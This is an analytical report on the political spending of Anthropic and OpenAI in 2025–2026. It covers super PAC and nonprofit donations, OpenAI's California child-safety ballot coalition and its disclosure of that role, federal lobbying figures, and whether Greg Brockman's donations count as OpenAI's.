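Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC rather than the nonprofit. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the FEC, dates the gift to 4 May. His gift carries no restriction like the one Anthropic placed on its own money. The Washington Examiner noted that the committee was free to use the gift for or against candidates.

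Five other Anthropic employees gave the committee nearly $2.2 million in the same quarter. Their gifts and Amodei's made up more than 90 per cent of what Public First raised between April and June. Public First passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in that period, so the employees' money almost certainly helped pay for the campaign for Bores, which Anthropic's own money could not fund.

Some trackers blur that difference. Citation Needed lists $3.15 million under the name "Anthropic PBC", but all of that money came from these six people's personal donations. It also describes the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic, though the company's $20 million was at most a quarter of what Public First Action said it had raised by the end of June.

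Anthropic has an employee-funded PAC called AnthroPAC. It registered with the FEC on 3 April 2026 and plans to give to candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties* reported that a bipartisan board would oversee it and that Anthropic's treasurer, Allison Rossi, had signed the registration.

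### Where the two companies' policies differ

The clearest difference between the companies is whether they fund 501(c)(4)s. Anthropic has given $40 million to one, which decides how to spend the money as long as it stays out of candidate elections. Lehane told Gold in February that OpenAI was giving nothing to such groups, although OpenAI's written statement in June did not mention them.

Anthropic also set up an employee-funded PAC in April, while OpenAI said in June that it had none. Anthropic openly shares a policy programme with the group it funds, whereas OpenAI says no outside political group speaks for it.

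Neither company is known to have given its own money to a super PAC, and OpenAI said in June that it never had. Anthropic's restriction applies only to its two gifts to Public First Action and is not a general promise to avoid super PACs. Leaders of both companies have personally given to super PACs.

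## OpenAI's reasons, tested against its own political spending

Lehane made two points in his interview with Gold that could justify OpenAI's refusal to donate. He said that the company wanted to keep control of its political spending and that AI should be an issue that "transcends partisan politics". Gold's story directly links only the first point to the refusal, and Lehane developed neither at length, so the arguments below are reconstructions.

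### Control

Written out, the argument from control is:

1. When a company gives money to an outside group, other people decide how to spend it.
2. OpenAI wants to decide for itself how to spend its political money.
3. So OpenAI should not give to outside groups.

Events at Build American AI, the nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, support the claim that donors lose control. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog, found in spring 2026 that the group was paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used the platform "without our knowledge" and that it had ended the engagement. If that is true, the people running the network didn't know what they were paying for, and its donors probably didn't know either.

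But the law lets donors keep control of a super PAC, which only has to stay independent of candidates and parties. A company that is free to give to super PACs may found one, supply all its money and choose its staff. It may also buy election advertisements itself, as *Citizens United* allows. So wanting control is a reason not to fund other people's groups, but not a reason to stay out of elections.

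Lehane set up Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, according to Lapowsky's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, and he sits on the board of Coinbase, one of its major contributors. Coinbase's chief operating officer, Emilie Choi, told Lapowsky that he had "helped us flip DC on its head". He evidently did not then see other people's control of super PACs as a reason for a company to avoid them.

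He may have judged that OpenAI's position was different. It sells to people of every political view, and some of its staff have strong opinions about AI policy. A former employee told Lapowsky anonymously that some OpenAI employees were stunned when the New Yorker described Lehane's work for the crypto industry in 2024. On this reading, OpenAI refused because of its circumstances, not on a principle about political money, and it could start funding super PACs if those circumstances changed.

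### Would a restricted gift solve the problem?

Anthropic barred Public First Action from using its gifts in candidate elections. A donor can therefore keep some of the control that Lehane wanted by setting a gift's purpose in advance.

The best reply is that a restriction like Anthropic's only rules out certain uses of the money and gives the donor no say over the scripts, targets or timing of the rest. It also does little to control what people believe about the donor. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, a headline had linked the company to spending for Alex Bores that its gift was not allowed to fund.

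This reply is sound but incomplete, because a donor can set stricter conditions than Anthropic is known to have set. It can fund a single project, pay in instalments and insist on approving the materials. OpenAI would then have about as much control over a gift to a 501(c)(4) as it has over a contract with an advertising agency. The argument from control is a strong reason not to give a group $20 million to spend on its general mission, but it has little force against paying the same group for a series of public meetings about AI in schools.

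Control can also make an outside group less useful to a company, since the group's value depends largely on people believing it speaks for itself. Lehane acknowledged something like this in January 2026, when OpenAI formed a partnership with Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology. He said the partnership appealed to OpenAI because Common Sense had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. A company can't get that kind of credibility from a group it controls completely, unless the audience doesn't know about the control.

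### Nonpartisanship

The other argument starts from the remark about partisan politics:

1. AI policy should transcend party politics.
2. Gifts to super PACs and 501(c)(4)s would tie it to party politics.
3. So OpenAI should not make such gifts.

The obvious objection is that many of these groups support both parties, so a company could give to them without favouring either. Public First Action has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. The Campaign Legal Center says the AI industry spends on candidates who will champion its cause "regardless of political affiliation".

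A defender of OpenAI can answer that a bipartisan super PAC still takes a side in each race it enters, and uses whatever attacks work. Leading the Future opposed Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's AI safety bill, the RAISE Act. According to Lapowsky, it ran ads accusing him of "enabling ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency, because he had once worked for the data company Palantir. Bores says he left Palantir over its contract with the agency, and one of Leading the Future's donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded the company. Immigration enforcement is one of the most partisan subjects in American politics, and it has nothing to do with the safety of AI models. A company that had paid for those ads could not easily say it was keeping AI out of party politics, even if the group divided its money evenly between the parties.

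Nonpartisanship doesn't easily explain refusing to fund every 501(c)(4), because a gift for public education, with a ban on election work, need not involve any candidate. Lehane told Gold that OpenAI wasn't giving to 501(c)(4)s at all, so control explains more of the refusal than nonpartisanship does.

Nonpartisanship also doesn't address what worries many critics of AI money. The Campaign Legal Center objects that a very small group of companies and rich individuals is drowning out ordinary voters, and it would object just as much if the money were split evenly between the parties. Neutrality mainly helps OpenAI, which has to deal with whoever wins.

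### Two rival ballot measures become one

OpenAI had already committed company money to one political campaign when Lehane wrote his memo. It concerned children and chatbots in California.

In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on children's use of chatbots. Common Sense Media had co-sponsored it and OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed it, according to KQED. Common Sense then proposed putting similar rules to voters in November 2026. In December OpenAI proposed a rival measure that largely repeated existing law, CalMatters reported. It would require chatbot companies to have a procedure for users with suicidal thoughts and to remind people every three hours that they were talking to an AI. Under the terms of both measures, the one with more "yes" votes would win. Common Sense called OpenAI's version a "cynical attempt to protect the status quo".

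On 9 January 2026 the two organisations announced a merged measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said that it had written the text. The measure would have required AI companies to:

- distinguish children from adults and apply protective settings to users under 18
- stop chatbots from simulating romance with children or making them emotionally dependent
- give parents controls, and alerts if a child showed signs of self-harm
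- submit to independent audits, with the results going to the state attorney general
- end advertising targeted at children

Common Sense gave up a ban on smartphones in schools and a ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk in the merger, CalMatters reported. It also gave up a provision letting individuals sue companies that break the rules (a "private right of action"), which left enforcement to the attorney general, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure*.

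Two other child-safety groups, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, warned lawmakers that the measure defined "severe harms" too narrowly to cover emotional distress, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. CITED's John Bennett added that changing the law later would take a two-thirds vote of the legislature. In March the privacy group EPIC (2026) signed a coalition letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure. The coalition noted that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenage suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, and wrote that "a company with this record does not get to write the rules".

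Common Sense replied that the measure would be the country's strongest youth AI safety law, whether voters or legislators passed it, but did not directly address the letter from CITED and Tech Oversight, LAist reported. When Lapowsky asked Common Sense's chief executive, Jim Steyer, whether he stood by the "cynical" remark, he answered, "We said what we said. Period." He has defended the deal as tactical, saying he would use whatever route got protections into law.

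OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told Lapowsky that "urgency around protecting kids" had driven the company's rival measure, and that the merged version was "exactly what we set out to achieve". Her explanation is hard to reconcile with the December text, which mostly repeated existing California law. If OpenAI had wanted the merged version from the start, it could have supported Common Sense's measure and asked for changes. The rival filing makes more sense as a bargaining position, and it worked fairly well as one.

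### The coalition's founders and funder

The campaign's committee called itself the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. In April 2026 the San Francisco Standard, drawing on emails and on named and anonymous sources, reported that many of the groups the coalition approached had not known OpenAI was behind it. Three later accounts retell that report without independently confirming it: Zukas (2026), in *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit*, on a VPN company's blog; Wilkins, in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*; and Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*.

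Three OpenAI lawyers formed the committee on 8 January, according to Zukas. Common Sense filed the merged measure the same day, and the merger became public the next day. The Standard described the coalition as "entirely funded" by OpenAI.

The $10 million is a pledge, which The Wall Street Journal reported in January. Gizmodo wrote in April that it was not clear how much OpenAI had given the coalition. The committee's reports to the state would show what it received and spent, but none of the three accounts includes a figure from them. OpenAI may well have paid less than it pledged, because the measure never reached a statewide advertising campaign, usually the most expensive part. For comparison, CalMatters noted that Uber, Lyft and other gig companies spent $200 million on their successful California ballot measure in 2020.

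### What the child-safety groups were told

The coalition first emailed child-safety groups in February, the month of Lehane's memo, and told them that Common Sense was sponsoring the measure. According to Zukas, OpenAI's name appeared only in the legally required small print on an attached flyer.

Also in February, Common Sense met groups that opposed the measure, and the sponsors put the ballot campaign on hold and turned to the legislature. Steyer had said in January that he would prefer a bill because it would save the cost of a ballot campaign. In March the coalition's public affairs firms began emailing groups to ask them to endorse a list of principles for children's safety instead of a ballot measure. Those emails did not mention OpenAI and no longer carried the small print. When the coalition launched publicly on 17 March, neither its homepage nor its membership page named the company.

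The coalition listed 14 member organisations at its launch. Two resigned after learning of OpenAI's role, and a third said it first heard of the connection when the Standard called. An unnamed nonprofit leader called it "a very grimy feeling" and described the emails as "pretty misleading". Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, learned of OpenAI's role in time and declined to join. According to Wilkins, he wanted advocates, parents and health professionals to set the rules for AI, not OpenAI.

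The emails also named the offices of state assembly members as collaborators. Those offices told the Standard that they had not spoken to the coalition about any bill, and one said it didn't know who was in the coalition, according to Zukas. This is at least as serious as leaving out the funder, because a small nonprofit deciding whether to sign would give considerable weight to legislators already being involved.

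Gizmodo asked OpenAI about its role and had received no reply by the time it published. In OpenAI's partial defence, its support for the ballot measure was public. It had announced the measure jointly with Common Sense, and Lehane had briefed reporters on it. A group that searched for the measure's name in February would have quickly found OpenAI's involvement. This defence is much weaker for the March emails, which promoted a list of principles under the coalition's name.

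Gizmodo and Zukas both suggested that OpenAI was creating demand for age checks sold by another of Sam Altman's companies, but neither offers evidence that this was why OpenAI backed the measure. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also chairs World, which offers biometric proof of age, so he might benefit from wider use of age checks. But the merged measure called for technology that estimates a user's age range, and a chatbot company could do that without World's product.

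### Senate Bill 1119

The legislature eventually passed its own bill, Senate Bill 1119. Senator Steve Padilla carried it with Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had written the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025. OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom on 28 August to support the new bill. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Newsom signed it on 10 September.

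Like the ballot measure, the law includes age checks, independent audits, parental tools and limits on targeted advertising. According to Lecher, it also sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and companies that fail to act could be held legally liable. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose family is suing OpenAI.

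Going through the legislature also removed one of the main objections to the ballot measure. Padilla had warned that a constitutional amendment would be too hard to revise. CalMatters reported that the measure would amend the constitution, while Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* said it would amend state law. Critics expected it to be hard to change either way. Legislators can amend an ordinary statute like SB 1119 with a simple majority.

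It is unclear how much OpenAI's campaign contributed. The threat of a ballot measure may have pushed legislators to act faster, and Steyer was already expecting a similar package from them in January. But Padilla and Bauer-Kahan had been writing chatbot bills before OpenAI proposed anything, and the coalition seems to have had little contact with the legislators it named.

In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI listed its "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act" among its contributions to children's safety. The February emails to child-safety groups had described the same measure as sponsored by Common Sense.

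### How the coalition measures up

OpenAI followed Lehane's argument about control. Its own lawyers set up the committee, it was the only funder, and the campaign switched from the ballot to the legislature when the sponsors' plans changed. Common Sense wrote the measure, so OpenAI did not control everything, but it had far more say than Anthropic has over Public First Action.

The campaign was also consistent with nonpartisanship. It supported no candidate, and Steyer told KQED that his group's polling showed voters of all parties overwhelmingly supported stronger protections. The disagreements were between a company and advocacy groups, and to some extent among Democrats, who hold most of the power in Sacramento. OpenAI had useful connections there, and Lapowsky points out that Ann O'Leary, who signed the letter to Newsom, used to be his chief of staff. That raises a fair concern about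 access, which is a separate issue from partisanship.

The coalition falls well short of the standards in OpenAI's 1 June post, in which OpenAI asked political groups to be honest about whom they represent and to avoid astroturfing. OpenAI published the post two months after the Standard's story, so the organisers weren't breaking a stated policy when they sent the emails. But it is reasonable to judge the coalition by the standards OpenAI asks others to meet.

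Honesty about representation is the easier of the two to judge. A group founded by one company's lawyers and funded only by that company represents the company, whatever else it represents. The group did not say so on its website or in its March emails. A careful reader could have learned who was paying from the legally required small print on the February flyer, but readers shouldn't have to look there to find out.

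Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate political influence, reviewed the website for the Standard and said it met the "classic definition of astroturfing". His judgement looks right. OpenAI could fairly reply that the coalition's members were real organisations with real concerns about chatbots, and that most did not resign. But a company's campaign can pass for a grassroots one even when its supporters are real, and this one did. Even NBC Bay Area, which named OpenAI in its television report, got the relationship backwards, describing the company as "joining forces with" the coalition, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*.

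OpenAI's control makes this worse. Leading the Future could blame a vendor for the fake journalists, and its donors could blame Leading the Future. OpenAI had no outside group to blame for the coalition, because the public affairs firms that apparently handled the outreach were working for a committee OpenAI had created and paid for.

Lehane's February statement that OpenAI was not giving to PACs was wrong if ballot measure committees like the coalition count as PACs and OpenAI had already paid it by 12 February. Lehane was probably thinking of committees that support candidates, since Gold's story was about Anthropic's gift. Around the same time, he told WIRED, in a passage that Obsolete quotes, that OpenAI had repeatedly explained to staff that it did not "directly" fund any super PACs. OpenAI's funding of the coalition does not contradict that narrower claim. Employees who heard in February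 that OpenAI was staying out of this kind of spending would still have had good reason to want to know about the $10 million.

### Federal lobbying

OpenAI also spends a growing amount on lobbying, which neither the February statements nor the June post ruled out. The federal figures come from OpenAI's quarterly disclosures.

| Period | OpenAI's federal lobbying | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.76 million | Wilkins |
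| 2025 | about $3 million | Wilkins |
| January–March 2026 | $1 million | Axios |
| April–June 2026 | $1.2 million | Quartz |

OpenAI spent a record amount on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and set another record in the second, according to Quartz (2026). It spent about $2.2 million over the two quarters, nearly twice what it spent in the first half of 2025. Anthropic spent more in both quarters, $1.6 million and then $1.97 million. Both spent much less than the largest technology companies.

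These sums are small next to the California pledge, which was more than three times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in all of 2025. If OpenAI paid even a third of that pledge, it spent more on the coalition than on its 2025 federal lobbying. The pledge was half the size of the Anthropic gift that prompted Lehane's memo.

Lobbying fits both of Lehane's reasons well. OpenAI chooses the lobbyists and the message, the disclosures name it, and lobbyists can talk to both parties. Lobbying also matches the June promise to argue "in our own name" better than the rest of OpenAI's political activity does.

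The federal figures, however, don't include lobbying in state capitals, where OpenAI has fought some of its biggest battles, or campaigns like the one in California. They also omit pressure that involves no reportable spending. In 2024 OpenAI reportedly put plans to expand its San Francisco offices on hold while it urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, an AI safety bill, according to Lapowsky. OpenAI declined to comment on the office plans.

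### Lehane's memo on the 2028 election

Nine months after the memo about donations, Lehane wrote another political memo, "2028: The AI Election". Politico published it on 2 November 2026, the day before the midterms (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*). Two days later, OpenAI's policy newsletter ran it as a personal essay (Lehane, 2026, *Special Edition*).

The memo sets five questions for presidential candidates, on safety and human control, taxes, children and jobs, affordability, and competition with China, but none on campaign money. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, interviewed Lehane about OpenAI's plans for after the midterms and described a drive on safety rules, data centres, jobs and international standards, but did not mention donations. So the memo is not evidence that OpenAI had renewed or abandoned its refusal to fund outside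 groups. It comes closest to the subject when Lehane lists "powerful financial interests" among the things that make Americans feel powerless, a view that critics of AI super PACs would share.

The memo is more relevant to nonpartisanship. Lehane doesn't endorse a party, and he writes that whichever party nominates a candidate with a convincing vision for AI could earn "a durable mandate to govern". He credits Republicans with "robust intellectual debates" about AI's effects on families and markets.

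Much of Lehane's practical advice is for Democrats, though. He tells them that opposing data centres won't be enough to win in 2028, even if it helped them in 2026. He imagines an early Democratic event where a moderator asks the candidates to raise their hands if they back a moratorium on new data centres. He warns that raising their hands could be "the 2028 version" of the 2002 vote for the Iraq war, a comparison that Stanciuc quotes. OpenAI needs data centres, so Lehane is also advising candidates to avoid a policy that would hurt his company.

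The memo is an attempt to influence what a party stands for, though not to help one party win. Democrats are about to hold an open primary and data centres have become a Democratic campaign issue, so a company with OpenAI's interests would naturally direct its arguments to them. VandeHei and Allen reported that the company timed its policy drive for a Washington in which Democrats would probably control the House. The memo also shows how far AI already is from transcending party politics. By Lehane's own account, one in five ads from Democratic candidates or groups mentioned data centres by early October.

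The memo fits better with control, since Lehane made the case himself, without an outside group. The label "personal essay" makes it less clear whose case it was. But OpenAI's newsletter introduced Lehane by his job title and sent the essay to its subscribers, and the essay covers the same subjects as the company's policy drive, so most readers would take it as OpenAI's view.

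## Whether the Brockmans' donations count as OpenAI's

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had already given to two super PACs when Lehane told CNN that OpenAI wasn't giving to any. They gave $25 million to Leading the Future in 2025 and another $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump. Their donations total $10 million more than Anthropic's two gifts to Public First Action. OpenAI says the donations were personal. If they were in some meaningful sense the company's, Lehane's statement was accurate about OpenAI's spending but misleading about its politics.

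### The network and its model

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with backing from Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several other technology investors. *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the group planned to support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding AI back, starting in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. The group's main policy aim is a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws.

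Two political consultants, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, run it. Vlasto worked for Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo, both New York Democrats. Moffatt was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and heads Targeted Victory, a conservative consulting firm.

They modelled the network on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Lehane set up and that Vlasto still advises on media strategy. Fairshake raised a very large fund, spent it against candidates who opposed the industry, and rewarded allies in both parties. In 2024 it spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. A fund like this works partly by deterrence, because a legislator who has watched a colleague lose may drop a bill before the super PAC spends anything against them.

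The lead committee, also called Leading the Future, raises most of the money and passes it on. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists three other super PACs in the network: Think Big, which focuses on Democrats; American Mission, which focuses on Republicans; and Building the Future, which in mid-October 2026 began running ads for candidates who favour data centres. Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4), runs issue campaigns.

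### Announced totals and filed totals

The network has consistently announced much more money than its super PACs have reported receiving.

| Date | Announced by the network | Donations to its super PACs, from FEC filings |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $100 million | about $25 million |
| End of 2025 | $125 million | about $50 million |
| April 2026 | more than $140 million | about $76 million |

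The first $25 million came from Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, on 22 August 2025, and the Brockmans' $25 million followed on 12 September. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) compared the $125 million the network said it had raised with the $50.1 million in its FEC filings for 2025. NOTUS put the year's filed total at $50.3 million, and the difference between the two filed totals is probably bank interest. Another $25 million came from Andreessen and Horowitz on 11 February 2026, the day before Lehane's memo. Axios reported that the network announced a total of more than $140 million in April.

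Very little new money reached the super PACs after that. The lead committee had raised $75.54 million by the end of March, according to Transformer's tracker, and about $76 million by midyear. Citation Needed gives a combined total of $80.8 million in December, but that probably includes $5 million twice, once when donors gave it to the lead committee and again when the committee passed it to Think Big. Without the duplicate, the total is about $76 million.

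The gap of more than $60 million probably exists both because donors gave to Build American AI, a nonprofit that doesn't have to report them, and because the network counted promises as money raised. Leading the Future claimed to have $70 million in cash at the end of 2025, NOTUS reported, but its first-quarter filing shows $39.3 million on 1 January 2026. It had sent its affiliates $10 million in December, and the remaining $20 million or so may have been in the nonprofit.

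But $70 million in cash is far less than the $125 million announced, and the network's known spending in 2025 was much smaller than the $55 million difference. Some of the $125 million had very likely been pledged but not yet paid. That may have included the Brockmans' second $25 million, which they never paid. With that money, they and the Andreessen Horowitz founders would have given a total of $100 million, the sum announced at the launch.

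The figure of more than $100 million in Gold's February story has the same problem, since the filings account for only about $75 million by that date.

### Whose money it was

A gift from a company's president could count as the company's in four senses: the company supplied the money, the company directs how the recipient spends it, the gift serves the company's interests, or the public sees the gift as representing the company, regardless of who paid.

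The evidence suggests that the Brockmans supplied the money themselves. The filings list a $12.5 million gift from each of them. Greg's entry lists OpenAI as his employer, but that isn't evidence of who paid, because committees have to ask individual donors where they work. Anna's entry lists no employer.

The filings also list contributions from companies, but none from OpenAI. The $25 million that arrived in February 2026 came from A16Z Capital Management LLC, and the committee attributed half to Andreessen and half to Horowitz. Perplexity, an AI search company, gave $100,000 in its own name.

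Brockman presumably owes much of his wealth to OpenAI, but his pay and shares are his own. His donations would count as OpenAI's if the company had secretly reimbursed him, but nobody has produced evidence that it did. Such a reimbursement would be a crime, because federal law forbids making political donations in another person's name.

The $25 million gift to MAGA Inc. passes the same test, because Lapowsky attributes it to Brockman and OpenAI stressed to her that he gave it in his personal capacity.

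### Who directs the network

OpenAI's position is weaker here, mostly because of Lehane. Before the launch he held talks with Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, according to The Washington Times' *Leading the Future*, a topic page that reproduces a Wikipedia summary. Lapowsky reported that the network "was created with Lehane's input" and cited a report in The Information that he "provides informal advice" to it. OpenAI says the organisers consulted him while setting up the group and that he is not currently involved. It is unclear when the advice stopped.

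Lehane may also have chosen Vlasto as one of the network's leaders. Transformer reported that people in AI policy circles believe he did, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied it when asked. The evidence is weak, but the two men's connection through Fairshake makes the rumour plausible. If it is true, Lehane chose one of the two people who, according to the network, make all its decisions. He could then have had a large influence on the network without giving it any instructions after the launch.

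An OpenAI spokesperson said earlier in 2026 that neither Build American AI nor Leading the Future had received "funding or any support" from the company. This is true only if Lehane's advice doesn't count as support from OpenAI. It might not count under the June post, which says employees may advise political groups in their personal capacities. But OpenAI employs Lehane to run its political strategy, and he was discussing AI politics with the person who does similar work for Andreessen Horowitz, so it is hard to see how those conversations were personal.

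Lehane, the executive who told staff that OpenAI wouldn't donate, also told WIRED that he had advised Brockman, the company's president, on his personal political spending, though only "in a very general way".

Nathan Leamer named OpenAI in his messages as one of Build American AI's four funders. Those messages are the most direct evidence that the funders have some control. OpenAI denies that it paid, which is consistent with the messages only if Leamer meant Brockman when he wrote "OpenAI."

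The filings give some support to that reading. Citation Needed also groups the network's donors by company, and its list has only four entries: a venture capital firm at $50 million, an AI company at $25 million, and two much smaller donors. The Brockmans' gifts are the only ones that match the $25 million. Someone who grouped donors this way could easily have described them as four entities, including OpenAI.

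But that explains only who paid. Leamer also wrote that the funders have a say, while Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesperson, said Moffatt and Vlasto alone make decisions about candidates, policy and operations. Those two claims conflict whether the funder was OpenAI or Brockman.

Both accounts could be partly right. People who run political groups usually listen to their largest donors, then make the decisions themselves. If Brockman had that kind of influence, it would be hard to tell whether he was using it as a private citizen or as OpenAI's president, because the subject was the regulation of OpenAI's industry. There is no direct evidence that he discussed strategy with Vlasto, but if he did, OpenAI's statement that it has no "visibility" into the network would also be hard to defend.

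The Brockmans supplied about a third of the super PACs' money and Andreessen and Horowitz about two-thirds, so even if the Brockmans had a say in how the super PACs were run, it would not have been the largest. The evidence shows that an OpenAI executive influenced how the network began, but not that OpenAI has directed it since.

### Whose interests the gifts serve

In an interview with WIRED, Brockman tied the donations to OpenAI's mission of making sure that highly capable AI benefits humanity. In a New Year's Eve post on X, he had described the couple's giving more broadly, as support for "policies that advance American innovation".

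A person can support a company's mission without acting for the company, and Brockman may sincerely believe that lighter regulation is good for everyone. But the WIRED interview makes the gifts harder to separate from his job. If OpenAI's president thinks that funding a super PAC advances OpenAI's mission, then by his account the company would have its own reasons to fund one.

The network's aims also overlapped with OpenAI's. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that both OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had supported a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed from a budget bill in 2025. Leading the Future and Build American AI then ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption. Sacha Haworth, executive director of the Tech Oversight Project, called OpenAI and the super PAC "two sides of the same coin". Her group, which campaigns against the power of large technology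 companies, argues that Lehane conceived the network and Brockman funded it to do OpenAI's bidding.

Shared interests are too common to show that the Brockmans gave on OpenAI's behalf. Preemption would also help Andreessen Horowitz's other investments and most large AI developers, and nobody thinks the Brockmans were giving on behalf of all of them. By the same reasoning, the personal gifts that Dario Amodei and his colleagues made to Public First would count as Anthropic's.

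MAGA Inc. is not an AI group, but the gift to it could still help OpenAI, which needs good relations with the Trump administration. The administration has promoted OpenAI's data centre plans. Lapowsky said the donation "couldn't have hurt". But OpenAI would benefit only if people in the administration associated the gift with the company.

### Whom the public takes the gifts to represent

Many people associated Brockman's giving with OpenAI. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) described a New York race as a contest between the two companies, although neither is known to have put its own money into it. The winner, Micah Lasher, also described it that way in his victory speech, telling "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either.

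After OpenAI disowned Leading the Future in its June post, Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher at the company, welcomed the post, saying staff could now show it to congressional aides, according to Transformer. The remark suggests that some aides had also been treating the network as OpenAI's.

The post got OpenAI's distinction into news stories such as *OpenAI draws a line between the company and a cofounder's political donations* (2026), but not all later coverage adopted it. Five weeks later, Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, described super PACs "backed by OpenAI and a16z" (Andreessen Horowitz), which is wrong if it means that OpenAI itself paid. The day after the midterms, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, called the network "OpenAI- and Andreessen Horowitz-linked". That wording is fair, because OpenAI's president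 and its head of global affairs both link the company to the network.

The public saw the Brockmans' gifts as largely OpenAI's, and the company let that impression grow for about ten months. It did not immediately respond to Quiroz-Gutierrez when the network launched, and in early 2026 it referred Lapowsky's questions about Leading the Future to the super PAC. A clear statement in August 2025 might not have changed many headlines, but it would have given reporters and politicians something to check.

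### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

The race in which Lasher spoke is the best available test of whether the network was working for OpenAI. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a candidate in that race and the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which OpenAI came to support.

Bores told Lapowsky that the network had announced its campaign so early to "scare anyone else from taking action". The spending figures fit that explanation. Citation Needed's tracker shows that the network spent $8.2 million against candidates over the whole election cycle and that, to the nearest $100,000, all of it was spent against Bores. Given their share of the funding, the Brockmans in effect paid about $2.7 million of that.

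The published counts of what each side spent differ.

| Count | Against Bores | For Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Stan | more than $8.1 million | about $15 million |
| Citation Needed and Transformer trackers | $8.2 million | $15.03 million |
| Rogelberg | $8 million | $19 million |

The figures for spending against Bores agree closely. Rogelberg's higher figure for Bores's supporters covers AI safety super PACs generally, while the other two count only Public First's network. Sledge gives $21.3 million for the two networks combined, about $2 million less than the sum of the trackers' figures, probably because the counts cover different dates or include different things. On any of these counts, Bores's supporters spent much more than Leading the Future did.

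Lasher won the Democratic primary on 23 June with 39 per cent of the vote, and Bores came second. This was a poor result for both networks. Lasher had been the favourite, with $10 million behind him from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and he promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Public First's side had wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode, noted that Leading the Future said nothing to celebrate Bores' loss, and took this as a sign that it knew it wasn't responsible. Calvin opposes the network, but its silence is at least consistent with his reading.

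The race gives some reason to think that OpenAI did not control the network. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after rewriting it to resemble California's existing law, and Lehane publicly praised her for aligning the two. OpenAI later held up the New York law as a model for Congress. A company that controlled the network would have had little obvious reason to let it keep spending millions against the law's author.

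This inference has a serious problem, because by June 2026 Leading the Future had also endorsed the RAISE Act while opposing its sponsor, Bores. OpenAI could likewise have liked the final law and still wanted Bores to lose, since Hochul had weakened his bill before she signed it and he could have written a tougher one in Congress.

Lehane's comments are slightly better evidence of separation. He told WP Intelligence, a Washington Post publication, that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics". The attacks were causing OpenAI trouble with its own staff, so it had a reason to change the tactics, and could have done so if it had controlled the campaign. But Lehane said this after employees had complained, when he had good reason to distance the company from the network. The race is therefore modest evidence that OpenAI didn't direct the network, and very little evidence either way about whether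 OpenAI wanted Bores to lose.

### Illinois SB 315 and the RAISE Act

OpenAI and the network also changed their positions on state laws at about the same time. OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. After employees objected, it dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315, according to Transformer. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 shortly afterwards, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act in the same period. A year earlier, both groups were campaigning for a federal law to override state laws like these.

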